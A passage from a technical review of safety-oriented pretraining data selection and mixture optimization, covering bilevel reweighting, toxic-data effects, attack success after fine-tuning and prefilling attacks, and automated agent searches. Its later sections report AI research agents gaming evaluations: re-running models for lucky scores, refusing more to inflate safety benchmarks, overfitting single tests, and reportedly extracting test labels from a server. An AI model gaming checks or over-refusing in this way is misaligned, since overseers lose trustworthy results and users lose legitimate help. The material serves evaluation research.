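Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, weight individual examples instead of datasets. Their method addresses a common problem, which is that fine-tuning a well-behaved model on new data can weaken its refusals even when most of the data is harmless. The developer has $N$ fine-tuning examples of mixed quality and a smaller trusted set of $M$ safe ones. SEAL looks for weights $u_i$ on the fine-tuning examples by solving

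$$\min_u\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\ell\big(\theta^*(u);\, z_i^{\text{safe}}\big) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*(u)=\arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}u_i\,\ell(\theta; z_i)$$

This is a bilevel optimization problem. The inner optimization trains a model on the weighted examples, and the outer one chooses the weights so that this model predicts the safe responses well.

Solving the inner problem again for every change of weights would take far too much compute, so SEAL trains two copies of the model side by side. One learns from the weighted examples and the safe set, and the other from the weighted examples alone. If the first copy has a higher loss on an example than the second, learning safe responses has made that example harder to fit, and SEAL lowers its weight. At the end, the developer fine-tunes on only the highest-ranked examples. Shen and colleagues report win rates 8.5%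 and 9.7% higher than with random selection on two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They also found that a developer can learn the weights on a smaller model and use the selected data to train a larger one.

A lighter version drops the second copy by assuming that a large model could fit every example almost perfectly, which would make that copy's loss close to zero. This assumption is plausible for a few thousand fine-tuning examples but false for a pretraining corpus, where much of the text is inherently unpredictable. The shortcut therefore doesn't carry over directly to pretraining.

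Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, found that in one of SEAL's original settings, 5% of the examples received 42% of the total weight. The other weights were too small for their order to mean much, which is a problem when a developer wants to keep most of the data. Shi and colleagues added a penalty for uneven weights, which cut the share of the top 5% to 13%. The penalty works like the KL penalty in Olmix, but with equal weights in place of the corpus's natural proportions.

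They tested the new method, S-BDS, on 25,000 answers to patients' questions, including 5,000 from a pool that an automated rater had scored as high-risk. Each selection method discarded a fifth of the answers without seeing the risk scores. The safe rate is the share of the fine-tuned model's answers that an automated judge considered safe for patients, and the health score measures their medical quality against rubrics written by physicians.

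| Fine-tuning data | Safe rate, Llama 3.1 8B (%) | Health score, Llama | Safe rate, Qwen3 8B (%) | Health score, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 25,000 answers | 57.30 | 15.10 | 79.83 | 30.78 |
| Random 20,000 | 62.88 | 14.58 | 81.76 | 31.23 |
| 20,000 chosen by SEAL | 64.67 | 18.85 | 82.62 | 31.32 |
| 20,000 chosen by S-BDS | 69.31 | 19.04 | 85.62 | 31.78 |

S-BDS had the highest safe rate on both models, but its lead is less certain than it looks. Dropping a random fifth of the data raised the Llama model's safe rate by 5.6 points, even though this leaves the proportion of risky answers in the data roughly unchanged. That gain is larger than the 4.6 points separating S-BDS from SEAL. All the runs used one random seed, so chance or the smaller amount of training could explain part of the gain.

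In a second experiment, which is closer to mixture optimization, Shi and colleagues fixed the number of training steps and varied the share of examples drawn from a safety-oriented set, with the rest coming from unscreened medical answers. As the share went from 0 to 0.5 to 1, the Llama model's safe rate rose from 38.0% to 55.6% to 74.7%, while its health score went from 19.9 to 21.3 to 19.8. In both the Llama and Qwen models, both scores improved as the share rose to 0.5, but beyond that the health score fell as safety kept improving. A complete S-BDS run took 7 to 8 hours on one graphics processor.

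### Why less toxic text can make a model harder to detoxify

In the medical experiment, more safety-oriented data made the model steadily safer, but the relationship is less simple in pretraining. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text. They added text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts, in shares ranging from 0% to 25%.

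Right after pretraining, the model trained only on clean text scored 41.4 for toxicity on Toxigen prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the model with 10% forum text scored higher, as expected, at 49.5. After post-training, the model with forum text scored lower than the clean-text model.

| Forum text in pretraining | Toxigen after supervised fine-tuning | Toxigen after DPO | Real Toxicity Prompts after DPO | Loss on general text after DPO |
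|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.27 | 38.86 | 29.67 | 2.71 |
| 5% | 38.40 | 33.91 | 19.85 | 2.70 |
| 10% | 37.62 | 27.45 | 13.02 | 2.73 |
| 15% | 37.45 | 26.88 | 13.19 | 2.74 |
| 20% | 38.20 | 29.34 | 15.97 | 2.75 |

DPO was far more effective on models pretrained on some toxic text, but toxicity started to rise again once that text exceeded 10% to 15% of the data. An optimizer that scored these models right after pretraining would choose the clean mixture, which did worst on both toxicity tests after DPO.

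Li, Chen and colleagues found a similar curve with steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a chosen concept as it generates text. With weak steering, the clean model scored 36.3 and the 10% model 16.3, with almost the same loss on general text. Strong steering lowered the 10% model's score to 2.6 but made its language modeling much worse, raising its loss from 2.62 to 3.23.

Their explanation is that a model has more concepts to represent than internal dimensions, so a concept that rarely appears in training has to share its direction with unrelated ones. Suppressing that concept then disturbs the others too. In a toy model with 12 patterns and 4 dimensions, a rare pattern overlapped less with the others as it made up more of the data. Simple classifiers applied to the language models' internal activity also detected toxicity more accurately after the models were trained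 on forum text.

The best share of forum text probably depends on model size, since a larger model has more capacity to represent toxicity separately. The experiment added the forum text to the clean text, which lengthened training from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens. If the number of training tokens were fixed, the forum text would displace useful text.

This reasoning does not justify adding dangerous virology to a corpus. Recognizing abuse helps a model avoid it, but in virology the knowledge itself is the hazard. Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models still learned to refuse questions about the subject that was filtered out.

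### Replacing harmful text instead of removing it

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) reached a compatible result with harmful requests. They scored web text from 0 (safest) to 5, trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of the corpus, and gave each model the same post-training with safety examples. After this post-training, nearly every attack failed on every model. They then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems unrelated to safety, and tested them again.

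| Pretraining data | Attack success after math fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8 |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8 |
| With text scored 1 to 3 rewritten to explain its risks | 33.6 |
| Also with refusal dialogues based on text scored 4 or 5 | 25.1 |
| Also with educational articles about why such requests are harmful | 20.0 |

Keeping only the safest text made the model slightly more vulnerable to attacks than no filtering. Each kind of added text reduced the attack success rate, and general test scores stayed about the same as with unfiltered data.

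The headline result of 8.4% also depends on a change in how the model generates text. Maini and colleagues inserted a warning tag throughout the unsafe text during pretraining. At each generation step, a decoding method called SafeBeam then discards the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to the tag. The five-step comparison better shows what a mixture can do, because it changes only the data.

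The work by Maini and colleagues also shows how a mixture optimizer could target behavior. Rewritten text, refusal dialogues and moral education could each be a domain with its own weight, so the optimizer could add data that teaches safety as well as remove hazardous data. They added these sets in sequence and did not search for the best share of each. A swarm of proxy models could do that, but only if the developer scored the proxies after the math fine-tuning, because a test before it would have found almost no difference between the corpora.

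### When the safety text arrives

Ordinary domain weights set how much of each kind of text a model sees, but not when. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same data sources and model size as Maini and colleagues. They pretrained each model on 600 billion tokens, starting with only safe text and adding the safety data after 0%, 20% or 60% of training, or never.

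With ordinary decoding, the models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest after pretraining, and the model that saw only safe text was the least safe. After fine-tuning on math, starting at 20% worked best. With SafeBeam, starting from the beginning was best at every stage of this comparison, probably because the model needs a lot of training to connect the warning tag with harmful text. The best data schedule therefore depends on the decoding method, which the developer might not choose until much later.

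Average accuracy on seven capability tests was slightly higher when the safety data was introduced earlier. It was 37.2% when the data was included from the start of training, 36.7% when it was added 20% of the way through, 35.6% at 60%, and 36.1% without it. Accuracy on trivia questions was 12.7% with the safety data throughout and 6.0% with safe text only, so discarding every document that a safety classifier flagged apparently also removed many ordinary facts.

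Starting earlier also means more safety data in total, so timing and quantity changed together. Sam and colleagues point out that safety did not rise steadily with quantity, which suggests timing matters too.

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) took a 1-billion-parameter model after 49 billion tokens of pretraining and trained copies of it on 500 million more tokens, using a different source for each copy. All the copies then went through identical supervised fine-tuning. Afterward, the copies given safety text and web text scored within about a point of each other on refusal, instruction following and general ability.

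The same DPO then lowered the web copy's refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points and the safety copy's by 24.0, averaged over three seeds. This protection appeared only when the safety text came last, and it almost vanished when the final window amounted to only a few hundredths of a percent of earlier training.

If the target model's training will end with a separate stage of high-quality data, the proxy models' training needs to end the same way. Refusal scores from a swarm of proxies trained on one mixture from start to finish may not predict the target model's refusal behavior.

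### Unsafe behavior from safe data

Even if an optimizer finds the right amount and timing of safety text, the model could still infer something harmful from harmless documents. To test this, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) built an artificial world of drugs and health outcomes in *Beyond Safe Data*. Some training sentences go from a drug to its effect, such as "drug B leads to heart failure", which is a useful warning. Others go from an effect to a drug that causes it. Only sentences of this second kind count as unsafe, and only when the effect is harmful.

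Models with 135 million parameters were trained on about 2.5 billion tokens, taught to refuse harmful requests, and then attacked in two ways. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. In a fine-tuning attack, the attacker trains the model further, in this case on benign data.

| Pretraining data | Prefilling attack success (%) | Success after benign fine-tuning (%) |
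|---|---|---|
| Unsafe sentences removed | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| Unsafe sentences rewritten with a warning | 43.0 | 62.0 |
| Every harmful outcome removed | near 0 | near 0 |
| Unsafe sentences removed, safety judgments inserted | 7.6 | 2.2 |

The filtered model had learned from side-effect warnings that drug B causes heart failure, and from harmless examples how to identify a drug from its effect. It combined the two to produce the forbidden answer. Also removing the warnings stopped this, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.46% to 53.89%.

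A mixture optimizer would have an advantage over a document filter here, because it could measure that the warnings raise the attack success rate even though each one is harmless. But it would face the same conflict as the filter, since the warnings also teach the model things it needs to know. An intermediate share of warnings might be a useful compromise. The artificial world would be an easy place to test this, because it already has four clearly separate domains. Olmix's rule calls for 15 runs, which would take about three quarters as much compute as its usual swarm of 75 smaller proxies.

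The method in the last row, Safety Reflection Pretraining, changes the documents rather than their proportions. At regular intervals in the training text, it inserts a short judgment of whether the preceding passage was safe. On ordinary web text, it kept the attack success rate of a 1.7-billion-parameter model at 7% after fine-tuning on harmful examples, compared with more than 75% for a standard model and for the model from Maini and colleagues. That result assumes that a company controls the fine-tuning, mixes in about 30 safety examples, and prompts the model to begin with a judgment. Without the safety examples and the prompt, the rate rose to 79.5%, so the method offers little protection for models whose weights anyone can download.

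### What to measure, and what it costs

Given these results, proxies should be scored on behavior only after a short, standard post-training. Supervised fine-tuning alone is not enough, because the models from Maini and colleagues looked equally safe after it, as did the two copies from Lu and colleagues. The post-training should also include DPO and a round of benign fine-tuning, with the attack success rate measured at the end.

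Olmix's 30-million-parameter proxies are probably too small to hold a conversation. Li, Tang and colleagues measured attacks on models trained on web text that were as small as 135 million parameters, so 135 million is a reasonable minimum proxy size. Training 75 proxies of that size at 20 tokens per parameter would take about 27% of the compute needed for the 1-billion-parameter target in the earlier examples, or 0.07% of the compute needed for the 7-billion-parameter target.

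Post-training a proxy adds little compute. Lu and colleagues used 100,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning and 60,000 pairs for DPO. At 500 tokens per response, one pass through both datasets takes about 5% of the compute for pretraining one of these proxies. Having an 8-billion-parameter judge read 5,000 of the proxy's responses adds about 2%.

The larger risk is that small models behave differently from large ones. Repeating the search with 1-billion-parameter models, the size used in the toxic-data experiment, would take much more compute. Each of those models took up to 12 hours to train on 16 H100 processors, so a swarm of 75 would need up to 14,400 processor-hours before any post-training.

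Optimizing the stages together means varying the post-training as well. This doesn't require pretraining more proxies, because the developer can post-train each one with several recipes. Three recipes would add about 20% to the compute for the 135-million-parameter swarm, and the developer could fit a separate surrogate for each recipe and compare the best mixtures. AutoMixAlign could also choose the post-training weights for each proxy, using about twice the compute of ordinary DPO.

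The surrogate would need a different shape too. Along any straight path between two mixtures, Olmix's log-linear function can only rise or only fall, so it can't represent toxicity that falls and then rises. A straight line fitted to the five Toxigen scores after DPO slopes downward, and an optimizer using it would add as much forum text as was available. A quadratic curve fitted to the same scores has its minimum at about 14% forum text. Adding a squared term for a suspect domain requires one more coefficient, and if the curve bends upward, the problem stays convex under a ceiling on toxicity.

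A developer concerned only with hazardous knowledge can reasonably score the proxies right after pretraining and save the post-training tests for the few mixtures that might become the final model. This is because, in *Deep Ignorance*, the gap in hazardous knowledge between filtered and unfiltered models persisted through further training on unrelated text.

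## Testing an optimized mixture and automating the search

An optimizer returns the mixture with the best score, but in a large search the best score is partly luck. The developer therefore has to retest that mixture with questions and model sizes not used in the search. AI agents can already run most of the search, but people still have to supply the tests and decide which results are good enough.

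### Why the winner looks better than it is

Suppose a developer tries many mixtures that all have a true hazard loss of 1.40 bits per byte. Random variation in training and measurement shifts each measured loss, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the developer keeps the mixture with the highest measured loss.

| Mixtures tried | Expected score of the winner | Expected score on a retest |
|---|---|---|
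| 1 | 1.400 | 1.400 |
| 10 | 1.415 | 1.400 |
| 100 | 1.425 | 1.400 |
| 1,000 | 1.432 | 1.400 |

The best of 100 mixtures seems to raise hazard loss by 0.025, although it is no safer than the others. This apparent gain is more than half of the 0.047 that was the largest gain available without harming ordinary biology in the earlier three-domain example. The problem is smaller with real mixtures because they do differ, but it remains. If the true differences are about as large as the random variation, roughly half of the best mixture's lead over the average will disappear on a retest.

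A surrogate makes this worse, as Olmix's solver comparison showed. With a safety objective, a mixture can look better than it is because the surrogate overestimates its hazard loss or underestimates its general loss.

An automated searcher may also deliberately exploit luck. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception, in open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters by changing the models' post-training. Each method they proposed got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. Five agents worked on each behavior for up to 48 hours and could read one another's results.

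Monitoring models flagged 39 of the 1,601 proposed methods as cheating. In 26 of these, the agent had re-run the same model hoping for a higher score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one flagged method reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky re-run. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that their best scores are biased upward even without cheating, because each was chosen from about 150.

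### How a search can beat the test

A mixture can also raise hazard loss reliably without removing any knowledge. For example, if the correct answers are short phrases and the optimizer cuts quizzes and question-and-answer pages, the model will give a lower probability to answers in that style on any subject. If the probabilities of a correct 12-byte answer and its wrong alternatives all fall by a factor of four, the loss on the correct answer rises by 2 bits over 12 bytes, or 0.17 bits per byte. That is more than three times the 0.047 available in the earlier example, but the model still prefers the correct answer as strongly as before.

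On a multiple-choice test, the same mixture might leave the model unable to pick a lettered option, so its accuracy would drop to 25%. A little fine-tuning on harmless quizzes could restore the score. A ceiling on the loss for ordinary biology questions would catch this problem only if those questions used the same format as the hazard questions.

The agents in the August study produced similarly narrow results when they had only one test to optimize. One team worked on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text the model is processing. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score on the benchmark the team was optimizing for. The method closed 2.0% of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and widened the gap by 11.9% on a third.

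Refusing more requests was another shortcut. On a benchmark of harmful requests, methods that failed a check for excessive refusal closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for methods that passed. A mixture optimizer could take a similar shortcut by making the model worse at biology in general.

Using several tests together worked much better. In the main experiments, agents optimized the geometric mean of their gains on three to five benchmarks, which gives no credit unless every benchmark improves. For all ten behaviors, the top method also beat the untreated model on a benchmark the agents had not seen. A developer searching over mixtures could use several hazard tests in different formats and set a minimum for each.

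### An acceptance protocol

The developer should fix every threshold before the search begins, then take one mixture, or at most a few, through these checks:

1. *Ask hazard questions that the search never used.* They should come from different source papers, because two questions based on one paper may test the same fact. Each time the developer changes the mixture after seeing a result, the hidden questions become part of the search. The August study therefore used three levels of test. Agents optimized one set of benchmarks, researchers used a hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, and an automated audit that played no part in the selection served as the final test.
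2. *Repeat the test in a second format.* If the search used bits per byte on short answers, the developer could test cloze accuracy or free-form answers. Giving the new model and the $p_0$ model the same brief training on harmless questions first would show whether the new model has only lost the format.
3. *Show that benign performance is intact.* The tolerance rule set out earlier amounts to a non-inferiority test, which presumes that the new model is worse until the results rule out a loss beyond the tolerance. General tasks and ordinary biology need separate tests.
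4. *Train at least one confirming model near the target's scale.* The developer repeats the first three checks on this model and a matching one trained on $p_0$.
5. *Test again after post-training.* Both models go through the same post-training. The developer then repeats the hazard tests, measures how much further training restores the knowledge, and checks what the model can do with a relevant paper in its prompt.
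6. *Compare the result with a plain filter.* If deleting the documents that a classifier flags gives the same hazard loss at the same benign performance, the search has added nothing.

The capability check in the August study shows why the presumption in the third step matters. A method failed the check only if the treated model's 95% confidence interval on some benchmark lay entirely below the original model's. With 200 questions and an accuracy of about 70%, each interval extends more than 6 points in both directions, so a method can pass despite a 12-point drop. All ten winning methods passed, but scores on IFEval, an instruction-following test, fell with every one of them, and with five they fell by 9.5 to 12 points.

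If the methods had no effect, ten falls in ten independent comparisons would happen only about once in a thousand times. Several of the comparisons shared a starting model, so they weren't fully independent, but chance is still an unlikely explanation. Chen, Wen and Kirchner say their check rules out a collapse in capability but doesn't show that capability is unchanged. Ruling out a loss of more than 2 points would take about 2,800 questions at the same accuracy, even if both models scored the same. Comparing the two models' answers question by question would require fewer.

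The confirming run is necessary because a developer can't extend results from an old mixture to a new one. König and colleagues cite several studies finding that scaling laws for model and dataset size hold only while the composition of the training data stays the same. They also warn against using a small subset of a benchmark's questions to estimate scores in the final tests, because these estimates fail for the best-performing models.

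Keeping the target's size but shortening the training would reduce the compute this run needs. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 140 billion tokens takes about 2% of the compute for a 6-trillion-token run, and training the matching $p_0$ model brings the total to about 5%. The full-size model can store rare facts, but they may not appear often enough in the shorter run for it to learn them. A fact that appears 0.12 times per billion tokens would come up only about 17 times. The developer should therefore repeat the hazard tests on the finished model.

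The filter should also get the same total compute as the optimizer. If the proxies use 7% of the target's compute, the filtered model should train on 107 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, or the developer should use the extra compute to try several filter thresholds.

### Agents that search for better data

An agent can search more kinds of data selection rules than a mixture optimizer can, because it writes a program instead of adjusting a fixed list of weights. *AutoData* (Meng, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) applied such an agent to ClimbMix, a 400-billion-token web corpus that its developers had already curated. The agent proposes a rule for choosing about 2.6% of the documents, trains proxy models on a sample of them, reads the score and revises the rule. The rule can use each document's length, repetitiveness, topic and format, and how well a small language model predicts its text.

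The proxies had 125 million parameters and trained on 0.42 billion tokens each. To reduce noise, Meng and colleagues trained four proxies per candidate, each with a different random seed. Agents using three language models produced 1,200 candidates, which is equivalent to about 800 hours on one H100 processor. Some searches minimized loss on held-out ClimbMix text, while others maximized CORE, an average score on 22 tasks.

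The best rule for reducing loss picks a third of its documents at random. It fills the remaining places by repeatedly drawing three documents, adding random noise to their scores and keeping the one with the best result. Documents score better if they have varied vocabulary, predictable text and typical length. Meng and colleagues then trained models of five sizes on the selected data, with three runs for each size.

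| Reduction in loss compared with random sampling (bits per byte) | 125 million parameters | 286 million | 537 million | 897 million | 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's rule, chosen for loss | 0.0009 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | −0.0003 | −0.0010 |
| Agent's rule, chosen for CORE | −0.0045 | 0.0003 | 0.0015 | 0.0012 | −0.0009 |
| RegMix | −0.0066 | −0.0052 | −0.0042 | −0.0055 | −0.0069 |

Meng and colleagues conclude that the agents' rules transfer up to 897 million parameters, because one of the two rules beats every baseline at each size up to there. But neither rule beats every baseline at all four sizes, so the conclusion depends on picking the better rule at each size, which is a form of selection. At 1.3 billion parameters, random sampling had a lower loss than both rules. The gains on CORE were not statistically significant at any size.

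The RegMix result is a reason for caution about mixture optimization in particular, because the mixture RegMix predicted to be best did worse than random sampling even in models the same size as its proxies. The surrogate was fitted to 128 proxies for 24 topics, barely more than Olmix found necessary. The test also favored random sampling, because the held-out text came from the same corpus in the same topic proportions.

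*Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests general-purpose coding agents on a similar job. It fixes the model, the training procedure and the tests, so the agent can change only the data. In the main task of its benchmark, Curation-Bench, the agent selects 10,000 of 665,000 examples for fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model that handles images and text. An automatic audit rejects datasets that overlap with the test questions. Each session allows ten attempts, and the best one counts.

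| Selection of 10,000 examples | Average score on eight tests |
|---|---|
| Random, average of ten runs | 31.9 |
| Random, best of ten runs | 32.5 |
| ICONS, a published method | 33.3 |
| Claude Code, average of three sessions | 33.7 |

The second row is the fair comparison for an agent that reports its best attempt, and the agent was still 1.2 points ahead. The agents were also reliable, with fewer than 10 crashes in over 500 attempts. But they explored narrowly. In one session, only two of the ten attempts introduced a new kind of strategy, and most of the others changed the proportions of the image sources. In effect, the agent was tuning domain weights by trial and error, without a surrogate.

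More structured instructions changed what the agents tried. When each attempt had to adapt a published method, the share of attempts that introduced a new kind of strategy rose from 27% to 67%. The best session scored 34.9, but another session with the same instructions reached only 32.6. Requiring evidence for every change lowered the average to 32.9, although the agents' reasoning was better grounded.

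Longer sessions of up to 50 attempts gave higher average scores, but some of the gain is luck. Given the variation between random selections, the best of 50 equally good attempts would score about 0.2 points higher than the best of 10 by chance alone. The agents also saw their scores on the same eight tests that determined the final result. Kang and colleagues recommend held-out evaluations and human or automated review before anyone uses data that an agent has selected.

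Agents can also keep a search going without supervision. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents ran 1,197 trials on three training tasks, and no human chose or repaired a trial after launch. Only 45 trials improved on the best result so far, while 592 ran properly without improving it. The agents could not edit the scoring code. On one task, agents with access to earlier results made 16 improvements in 200 trials, compared with 3 for agents without that access.

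Similar loops already use safety scores. *A3*, by Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), describes an agent that fine-tunes models to reduce safety failures with minimal human intervention. A mixture optimizer can change only the data, and the August study offers mixed evidence on how much such an agent can do under that limit. On sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, agents limited to data and standard fine-tuning closed at most 6.0% of the gap, compared with 26.4% when they could also change the training method.

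In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 could change only the training data of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit of ten behaviors. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full safety training, closed 72% of it.

The study also suggests that a long search has diminishing returns. On the prompt injection audit, where lower scores are safer, the untreated model scored 8.7, a mid-leaderboard method scored 2.5, and the winner scored 2.1. On the deception audit, the winner did no better than the mid-leaderboard method. This analysis covered only four methods for each of two behaviors, but a developer might do well to stop searching early and spend the remaining compute on tests.

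### Using attribution to choose what to change

Results from agents and mixture optimizers usually show that a change helped, but not why. Training-data attribution estimates how much particular training examples contributed to a model's behavior. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (November 2026) argued that developers should use these estimates to find properties of text that matter, turn them into selection rules and test the rules on new data. Attribution might reveal documents that teach a model hazardous knowledge but look harmless enough that a classifier would miss them.

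Their position paper reports no new experiments, and its main example is a study of toxicity by Coalson and colleagues (2025). Removing the 10% of documents with the highest attribution scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33% but worsened the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, by 21%. Penalizing selected tokens during pretraining, about 2% of the total, worked much better, reducing toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10. Tokens chosen with a 160-million-parameter model also worked for models of up to 1 billion parameters. But all the models trained on the same text, so the study doesn't show that the underlying rule would work on a new corpus.

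Matlin and colleagues want developers to judge every data change by its effects on its target, neighboring abilities, safety and general language modeling, and not to let a gain on one offset an unacceptable loss on another. They say their position would be refuted if rules found through attribution failed to beat simpler selectors on new corpora at equal total compute, including the compute used to discover the rules. If attribution does work for hazardous knowledge, it also creates a risk, because it could help someone identify and concentrate the text that teaches a dangerous skill.

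### What people still decide

Software can sample mixtures, train proxy models, fit the functions and solve for the weights, and agents can write and repair the code. People still have to decide what the search's score should measure. This includes whether the history of bioweapons counts as hazardous in the same way as virology, and how much help with ordinary biology a medical student should lose for a given reduction in risk.

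The hidden tests should also be held by a group that doesn't choose the mixture. That group should report only whether a model passed, since detailed scores would help guide the search, and it should limit the number of attempts. The hidden data also needs access controls. In the August study, the operating system prevented the agents from reaching it. Anthropic notes in its summary of the work that Claude can cheat by extracting test labels from a remote server.

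This human work is probably now the bottleneck. An agent in the August study cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for an experienced researcher. The agents' best methods beat the best human proposals for all seven behaviors the researchers worked on, although the researchers couldn't revise their ideas. Starting an agent from a human idea didn't improve its results. But the choice of benchmarks largely determined whether a method generalized, and the agents have nothing to optimize when a danger is too new or rare to have a benchmark.

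This is only part of the problem for pretraining mixtures. The agents did well at tasks where a trial takes minutes, but a developer can run very few trials near the scale of a large model. *AutoData*'s rules lost their advantage at 1.3 billion parameters even though the goal was clear and easy to measure. Better hidden tests would have exposed that failure but not prevented it. Easier search also increases the need for good tests, because each additional candidate is another chance for a mixture to score well by luck.
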